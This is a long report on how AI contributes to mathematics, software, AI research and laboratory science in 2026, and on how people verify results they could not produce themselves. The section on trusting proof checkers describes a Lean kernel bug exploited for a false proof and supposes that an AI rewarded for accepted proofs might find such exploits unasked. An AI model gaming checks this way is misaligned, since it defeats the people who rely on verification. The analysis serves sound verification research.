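The release is also valuable because it shows how often the model failed. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, and a single prompt was not enough for the remaining problems, which number more than 3,600. Expert guidance might have led to progress on many of them or hardly any. There is no comparable failure rate for mathematicians who worked closely with an AI, because people rarely report attempts that made no progress.

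### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. It consists of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, which independent groups checked within a day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the note at length and gives a timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November, when the proof covered a more general form of the hypothesis. The work therefore took about six weeks, although Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student.

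The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a similar statement, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, how many times over a function is zero at the same point. Mathematicians can find the multiplicity for polynomials by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument needs a substitute.

Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and that he guided the work to the right setting in which to repeat them. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 if X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude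 supplied tens of comparable steps and "far outpaced me" near the end.

Even so, it is unclear who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding it and Claude with its length, while Freedom Bunker (2026) credits Claude with the whole step. Alpöge says the ideas in the toy problem "led us" to examine such chains, which fits either account.

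Alpöge may not be able to settle the matter from memory. He says in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them comes from a machine-written summary. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he also admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used. It also says Claude was clearly not working autonomously, but this too is based on what Alpöge has written.

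A human proof may also exist. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 940-page manuscript without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it, and Masullo says it has problems and is far from ready. If it is correct, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's contribution would have been to prove it sooner and in a different way. If it fails, we still won't know whether Claude needed Alpöge's help to prove the hypothesis.

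### Guidance from a specialist

On 2 December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some extensions of the whole numbers, a number can break down into primes in more than one way. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Radar Digital reports that a team of AI agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano (*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026).

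"Guidance" could mean that Pagano picked a case within reach, warned the agents against hopeless approaches, or gave them a key idea, which would be very different contributions. The word could equally describe Sumner's encouragement or Alpöge's choice of setting, so we can infer only that the company did not describe the work as fully autonomous.

### Why contributions are hard to attribute

Nearly every account of who did what comes from somebody with an interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models and gain if their systems appear to need little help. Mathematicians usually gain if their own part looks large. Alpöge has both interests. He released a proof praising Claude the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, but the praise gives Claude credit that he could have kept for himself. Where company accounts are wrong, I expect them mostly to understate human input.

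Complete logs would help only somewhat in establishing who had which idea. According to the record of the zeta-function work, which draws on full transcripts, Claude credited one subagent with a repair that another had proposed. If an AI misremembers which of its own copies had an idea, a person who has exchanged thousands of messages with it will not do much better.

It's also hard to say where a project ends. In August, Alpöge announced in a paper written using Claude that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means roughly that it can be described consistently with complex numbers. The question had been open since 1947. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford found the paper so poorly written that it would take a while to check. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then did the computations himself and wrote a note that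 streamlines the argument. Engel had no part in finding the structure, but other mathematicians will use his note, which is a human contribution to the result.

### Is the human part shrinking?

Human involvement did not decline steadily from May to December. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Humans were least involved in August, with Sumner, and in October, with the single prompts. Specialists were prominent again in November and December. Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to Navier–Stokes in November and, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, announced a blow-up that needs no outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's.

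But the problems were also changing. The Riemann hypothesis is far harder than most of the problems in the October release, so similar amounts of help in August and November would mean that people were contributing less relative to the difficulty. Mathematicians also choose which problems to work on. If they prefer the most famous ones, those results will include human contributions even if the AI could have produced them alone.

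I think the human contribution to moderately difficult problems has probably shrunk, because by October one prompt was enough for hundreds of them. For the hardest problems, the best evidence comes from three attempts on the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Claude tried with encouragement from a non-mathematician and failed. In September, OpenAI's agents worked on all the open prize problems, and staff moved them to Navier–Stokes before they had solved the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Claude worked with Alpöge and succeeded.

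We would expect this pattern if an expert's choice of setting was essential, but other things changed too. Alpöge may have used a better model or far more computing. He could also build on the result that OpenAI announced in October, and the September attempt lasted only days. A fair test would run the same version of Claude twice, with the same computing budget and literature, once with Alpöge's choice of setting and once without it. Nobody has reported running this test. It would have to use the model from November, because later models will probably have the proof in their training data.

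## How is work being divided in software, AI research and laboratory science?

For mathematics, we had to piece together who did what from accounts of individual proofs, whereas software companies record every change to their code. The leading AI developers have also begun to publish counts of what their agents do. People now write much less of the code themselves, but it is less certain how much faster the work as a whole gets done.

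### From writing code to handing it over

At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said engineers now supervised teams of agents rather than only prompting an AI to complete their code. An engineer who works this way writes down what a change should do and how to tell whether it works. The agents read the existing code, write the change, run the tests and submit the result. The engineer then accepts it, sends it back with comments or fixes it by hand.

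How much work people hand over to AI depends on the task. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, typed all his own code, without autocomplete, until about 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that by March 2026, AI was finishing in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week to code, but he still would not let it design a whole system.

The share of AI-written code is a poor measure of who does the work. A line counts as AI-written even if an engineer specified it in detail, and some of the growth in that share comes from company policy. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by late 2025. A team with a target like that may use agents even when writing the code by hand would be quicker.

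### Does AI make developers faster?

The best-known experiment on this question is now dated. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models of the time, and they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

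The slowdown occurred with tools that are now long out of date, among developers who knew their code unusually well. But the developers also misjudged their own speed, which remains a reason to be careful with surveys that rely on such estimates.

METR later repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to Philipp Dubach's summary, developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although a slowdown can't be ruled out for either group. METR (2026) thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because more developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and the trial therefore lost many of those who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

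Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra work that was not worth doing before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

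Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this increase implies for a researcher's total output. On every standard economic model he tried, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled it. He had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before. AI can easily write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, and the estimate would then be too high. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

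Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in coding led to smaller gains in software releases. They attributed the difference to the human steps in between, and estimated an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a simple model with that elasticity, where both kinds of effort start equal and count equally, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not.

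### How long can agents work alone?

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, from a few seconds to about eight hours. METR's best-known measure of AI ability, a model's time horizon, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure the model's own speed, so an agent may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a human expert four hours.

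OpenAI has applied a scale similar to METR's to its researchers' real work, rather than to prepared tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours on their own in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. Success would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks suited agents, but the figures would understate the improvement if they began delegating more ambitious tasks.

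The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI published three of these figures in its summary, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report, adds the other two:

| Kind of task at OpenAI | Share agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
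| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Researchers still start far more agent work than they could do themselves. By October, OpenAI's agents were working about 46 hours per researcher every calendar day, or 5.7 eight-hour days, up from about four hours in May. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching agents could give about ten minutes to each hour of agent work. At peak times, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

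Reviewing has therefore changed from when one engineer read another's code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In the ten minutes, the reviewer has to find those mistakes and decide what the agents should do next.

### What the AI developers count

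Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a figure that seems to give the share of work AI does by itself. The figures, 11.9%, 26% and 46%, can't be used to rank the companies because each counts something different.

| Developer and month | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | 11.9% | Code changes with very little human involvement |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development in which Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
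| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | Tasks of two to four hours that agents complete alone |

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a three-hour task, watches it work and corrects it once. Anthropic could count this as work that Claude leads. Google DeepMind might count it among changes that a person steered, and OpenAI might not count it as a success for the agent.

By Google DeepMind's count, about 88% of code changes still needed a person. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* explains that a person either steered these changes or contributed to them directly. This is compatible with AI writing more than 75% of the company's production code, because an agent can write every line of a change while an engineer tells it what to try next. The share of changes that engineers handed over completely had grown slowly, from 7.5% in April to about 12%.

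The same report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence. The company interviewed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is about 30% faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the finding is consistent with either a real speed-up of 30% or none. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

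Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, sounded more impressed. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) describes a Financial Times interview in which he credited recursive self-improvement with driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. He used the term to mean AI that helps people build its successor, not AI that does so alone, and he said Google would keep human oversight.

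The interview and the report don't necessarily conflict. Google released three more models after Argon, and Kavukcuoglu may have seen an effect in those that was too small or too recent to appear in the index. But he offered no measurement, and a company that plans to spend about $205 billion in a year has reason to describe its progress as accelerating. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he gave much of the credit to investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. The October report is better evidence than the interview, although it provides little information about what happened in November.

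### Anthropic's faster progress

Anthropic's figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without humans. At level 3, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", as in the table above. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The ratings therefore depend on how well those records reflect who did the work.

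METR then examined whether this had made Anthropic faster. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and they attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Without that contribution, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, based on these central estimates.

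This is the strongest sign so far that AI speeds up AI research, and it comes from outside Anthropic. But METR relied on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying that the details could help other developers go faster too, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for much of the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for the models Anthropic had released could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old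 rate. The steadier acceleration appears only when the unreleased models that METR was allowed to see are included.

The speed-up comes from research that still involves people. Anthropic's staff told METR that the work advanced mainly through AI assistance. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Who has the ideas?

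OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the people who worked on pretraining (the long first phase of a model's training) attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

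These recollections come from a few people, and the difficulties with Alpöge's proof show how hard it is to remember who thought of what in a long exchange with an AI. Still, OpenAI sells Codex, so it had little reason to understate Codex's contribution. Its records of agent use also support the recollections. When OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", people were still setting priorities and judging results, and agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

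### Laboratory science

Biology research also requires someone to grow the cells. Published experiments with three systems from 2025 show which of the other steps AI had taken over.

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked explanation was one they had already confirmed in experiments but not yet published.

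*Google Research Head Yossi Matias* (Kantrowitz, 2025) mentions a cancer hypothesis that held up in living cells. It came from C2S-Scale, a model from Google and Yale University trained on the activity of genes in single cells. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and one of its surprising candidates worked when people tested it on human cells.

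Robin, an AI system built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, covered the most research steps. Ghareeb and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested helping cells in the retina clear away debris. It then proposed drugs to test, analysed the results and planned a follow-up experiment. Its final candidate was ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for another eye disease.

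| Step | AI co-scientist | C2S-Scale | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People |
| Ranking the hypotheses | AI | AI | AI |
| Bench work | People, beforehand | People | People |
| Interpreting the results | People | People | AI |

All three results concern cells in a laboratory, so none shows that a treatment works in patients. The co-scientist also succeeded partly because the microbiologists gave it a well-chosen question whose answer they already knew. An AI that had to work out which question was worth asking would have a harder job.

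In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky of the co-scientist team says she expects choosing experiments to become the new bottleneck, because AI can generate thousands of research ideas but no laboratory can test them all. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses in an afternoon and a laboratory can test 20 a month. Testing them all would take just over four years, however fast the AI was. A better AI helps mainly by ranking the good ideas first. If one idea in 100 is right, the laboratory needs about 100 tests, or five months, to find one. If one in ten of the ideas the AI ranks highest is right, it needs about ten tests, or two weeks.

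Beyond that point, the limit is how long the experiments take. More microscopes and robots let a laboratory run more tests at the same time, if it can pay for them, but they don't make cells divide faster. Robin's follow-up experiment depended on the results of the first, so extra equipment would not have let the researchers run both at once. Trials in people are slower still. If doctors need to know whether patients are better off after two years, the trial takes at least two years plus the time to recruit the patients, and a safety problem can force researchers to return to an earlier stage.

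These delays give laboratory scientists time to think between results, which software developers have lost. A biologist who waits three weeks for cells to grow can read the AI's next proposal properly, so it is easier to keep pace with AI in the laboratory than in software, even where AI's lead in ability is just as large.

### Why checkable work goes first

Waiting times explain why biology moves more slowly than software. Within software, agents have taken over some kinds of work much faster than others, depending partly on whether a computer can check the result.

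Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of video games can check their work unusually well. They write code that might have produced the finished game, compile it and compare the result with the original. If the two match exactly, the code works. An AI agent can repeat this process thousands of times without asking anyone. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains why the automatic comparison suits agents so well. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game, but by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do the work. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). People could still choose which game to rebuild, but choosing takes far fewer people than rebuilding did.

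Scientists modernising old software have a similar check, because they can compare the new version's results with the old one's. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight such projects, mostly in biology. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where fragments of genetic code belong in a genome. When the team ran both versions on 10,000 short fragments from yeast, the results matched in more than 99.8% of cases. Another rewrite cut a job from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. But the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. A rewrite that matches the old program perfectly also repeats any systematic errors in it, and a person has to notice them.

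Open-ended research has no original to compare the agents' results with. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested agents on such research in August 2026. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The human authors of those unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

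The agents failed even though the reviewers found some of their proposed directions impressive. They soon dropped those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers raised objections, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both runs ended with less than half the budget spent.

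Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and the team acknowledges that it includes well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement. The same models might also have done better with a better set-up for managing time and feedback. But the details come from more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs, and they fit what OpenAI's researchers say about agents' weak research judgment.

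Three members of that team, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, returned to the contrast in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describing a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so the gap could grow even if agents are getting better at open-ended work. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but few such problems exist for deciding which research project to drop.

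Checking is only part of the explanation. At OpenAI, agents did worst at writing code to run models for users, even though engineers can test that code for speed and errors. They did better at answering technical questions, although answers are harder to score automatically. The code has to fit into a large existing system, and one wrong part can spoil the rest, whereas an answer stands alone. An automatic check makes it easier to find out that an agent has failed, so people can stop supervising each attempt, but it doesn't ensure that any attempt will succeed.

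### Measurements, impressions and forecasts

In all three fields, the best-supported change is that AI does more of the work between a person's instruction and a person's decision on the result. Companies' records of code and agent use show this, though each company counts differently. The evidence that research as a whole has sped up is weaker, consisting mainly of METR's estimate for Anthropic, along with a Google DeepMind figure that could be due to chance. Researchers have so far mostly credited people with the ideas, but their accounts are the only evidence on this point.

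People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have tended to exceed the measured effect. The developers in the 2025 trial felt faster with AI but were actually slower. At Anthropic, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two numbers measure different things, since much of what slows a laboratory down is outside any one person's work. METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence because they gave them quickly in informal polls.

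Forecasts have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI in October thought full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress within a year, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it had no confidence in that conclusion.

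One OpenAI pretraining researcher still felt more able than AI agents to judge which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

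## Can people check and understand results they could not have produced?

If AI comes to judge research ideas better than researchers do, people will have to decide how to treat work they could not have done themselves. They may want to check that a result is correct, check that it answers the intended question, or understand why it holds. Mathematicians used to do all three at once when they read a proof, because they had to follow the argument to check it. Software can now check a proof that nobody has followed. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote in November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

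### When checking is easier than finding

Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking it takes one multiplication. Much of mathematics and engineering is also easier to check than to produce, because the checker never has to see the failed attempts. For example, a reader of Claude's theorem about the zeta function can ignore the 650 failed ideas that came before it.

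Checking is much harder for some kinds of claim. If an AI reports a bug in a program, an engineer can confirm it by running the program on the offending input, but if the AI reports that there are no bugs, the engineer may have to repeat the whole search. Claims about the distant future, such as whether a drug will be safe over 20 years, cannot be checked quickly either. To judge whether an AI chose the best of 50 possible research projects, a reviewer would need to know how the other 49 would have turned out. If people have not yet decided what they want from a piece of work, they have no standard to check it against.

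AI has advanced fastest on work that can be checked, so people can often verify its results in the fields where it is furthest ahead of them.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November is the most extreme example so far. It consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages. A mathematician who carefully read ten pages a day would need about 26 working years to finish it.

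Lean has a large outer part that translates what a person or an AI writes, including shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks every step in that language against fixed rules. Mistakes in the translation should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks the output.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who founded the Xena Project, had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean" eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers:

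| Buzzard's question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | It is the definition already in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched byte for byte |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Comparison software matched the final theorem to Mathlib's definition |
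| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | It passed several independent checkers and uses only Lean's three standard axioms |

Whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis matters most, because a person has to judge that. The definition fits on one line, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), along with the theory of the zeta function that it relies on. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. That test would probably have revealed a mistake in the definition.

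One independent checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes to check the proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

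In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that there is no denser way to stack spheres than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain of the Riemann proof within days, largely because Alpöge released it already written in Lean, whereas Hales's group had to write their formal proof by hand afterwards. AI has since made it less work to formalise older proofs too. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and that Claude did it in 11 days with a few short instructions from a person.

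ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said no human understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet.

### What people still have to trust

Kernels can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Kumar produced it with AI help, and it passed Lean's checks only because of a bug in the official kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers published a fix within an hour, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

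The false proof could also get past Lean's recommended comparison tool. Lean's release notes (2026) report that the nanoda checker did not have the same bug, but that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. Agreement between checkers is therefore excellent evidence against an accidental error, but somewhat weaker evidence against a proof designed to exploit their bugs. An AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such exploits without being asked.

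There are good reasons not to worry about this in the Riemann case. The July bug was fixed months earlier, the proof passed many checkers, and two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". People still have to trust the computers that ran the checks, the axioms and the definitions in Mathlib.

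People should not trust a proof just because a checking program shows a tick. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed what looked like a very short checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). It exploited a flaw in how the proof checker Lean cuts up text, which happens outside the kernel, the part that verifies proofs. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so AI is also helping people repair the tools they use to check AI.

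### Does the theorem answer the question?

A proof can be correct and still not prove what was asked. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize Problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved only "weak existence". Roughly, this means the model showed that a limiting theory exists, but not that it has the properties physicists need. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes weak existence on its own. No proof checker could have caught this, because whether a proof solves the problem depends on what the people who set the problem wanted.

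The written explanation may also differ from the proof that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument used an incorrect factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

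They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives to control a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Another part of the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore holds, but a mathematician who spends months on the paper may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. *Unit* (2026) proposes making the text and code easier to compare by giving each idea in the text a definition with the same name in the code.

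The Riemann hypothesis is also unusually easy to state. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalise one of his theorems. Fewer than ten lines of the text reduced the theorem to a statement about undergraduate-level objects. Lean users took six months to formalise the eight-page proof of that statement, then over a year to formalise the reduction, Buzzard recalls in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). He has always opposed trusting AI to formalise definitions. If AI systems begin to build new theories with their own definitions, people will have many more definitions to check.

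### Proofs about software

Engineers have wanted the same kind of certainty for decades but could rarely afford it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography (interview in Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*). Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

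In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude sometimes had to patch bugs first. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than testing, because even a 16-byte input can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values, too many for anyone to try.

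The guarantee applies only to test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time. It does not cover every program that uses the library, code that runs several tasks at once, or longer inputs. It also does not rule out wrong answers, since a program can give one without crashing.

Software that has been proved correct can still have faults outside what the proof covers. Ten AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct. A tester writing on kirancodes.me attacked it and found no errors in the proven code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which nobody had thought to rule out in the specification, the formal description of what the software must do. The other was in the underlying software that runs Lean programs.

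An engineer can therefore rely on a proof without reading it, but somebody has to read the specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how this works for cryptographic code. Tools convert the code into Lean, a library supplies the mathematical specification, and AI systems fill in the proofs. The kernel catches any mistake in the AI's proofs, but it does not check whether the conversion was faithful or whether the specification describes what users need.

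### Judging without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and neither do medical recommendations, business plans or essays. A weaker judge therefore needs some other kind of help, such as an AI critic that points out faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It found more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

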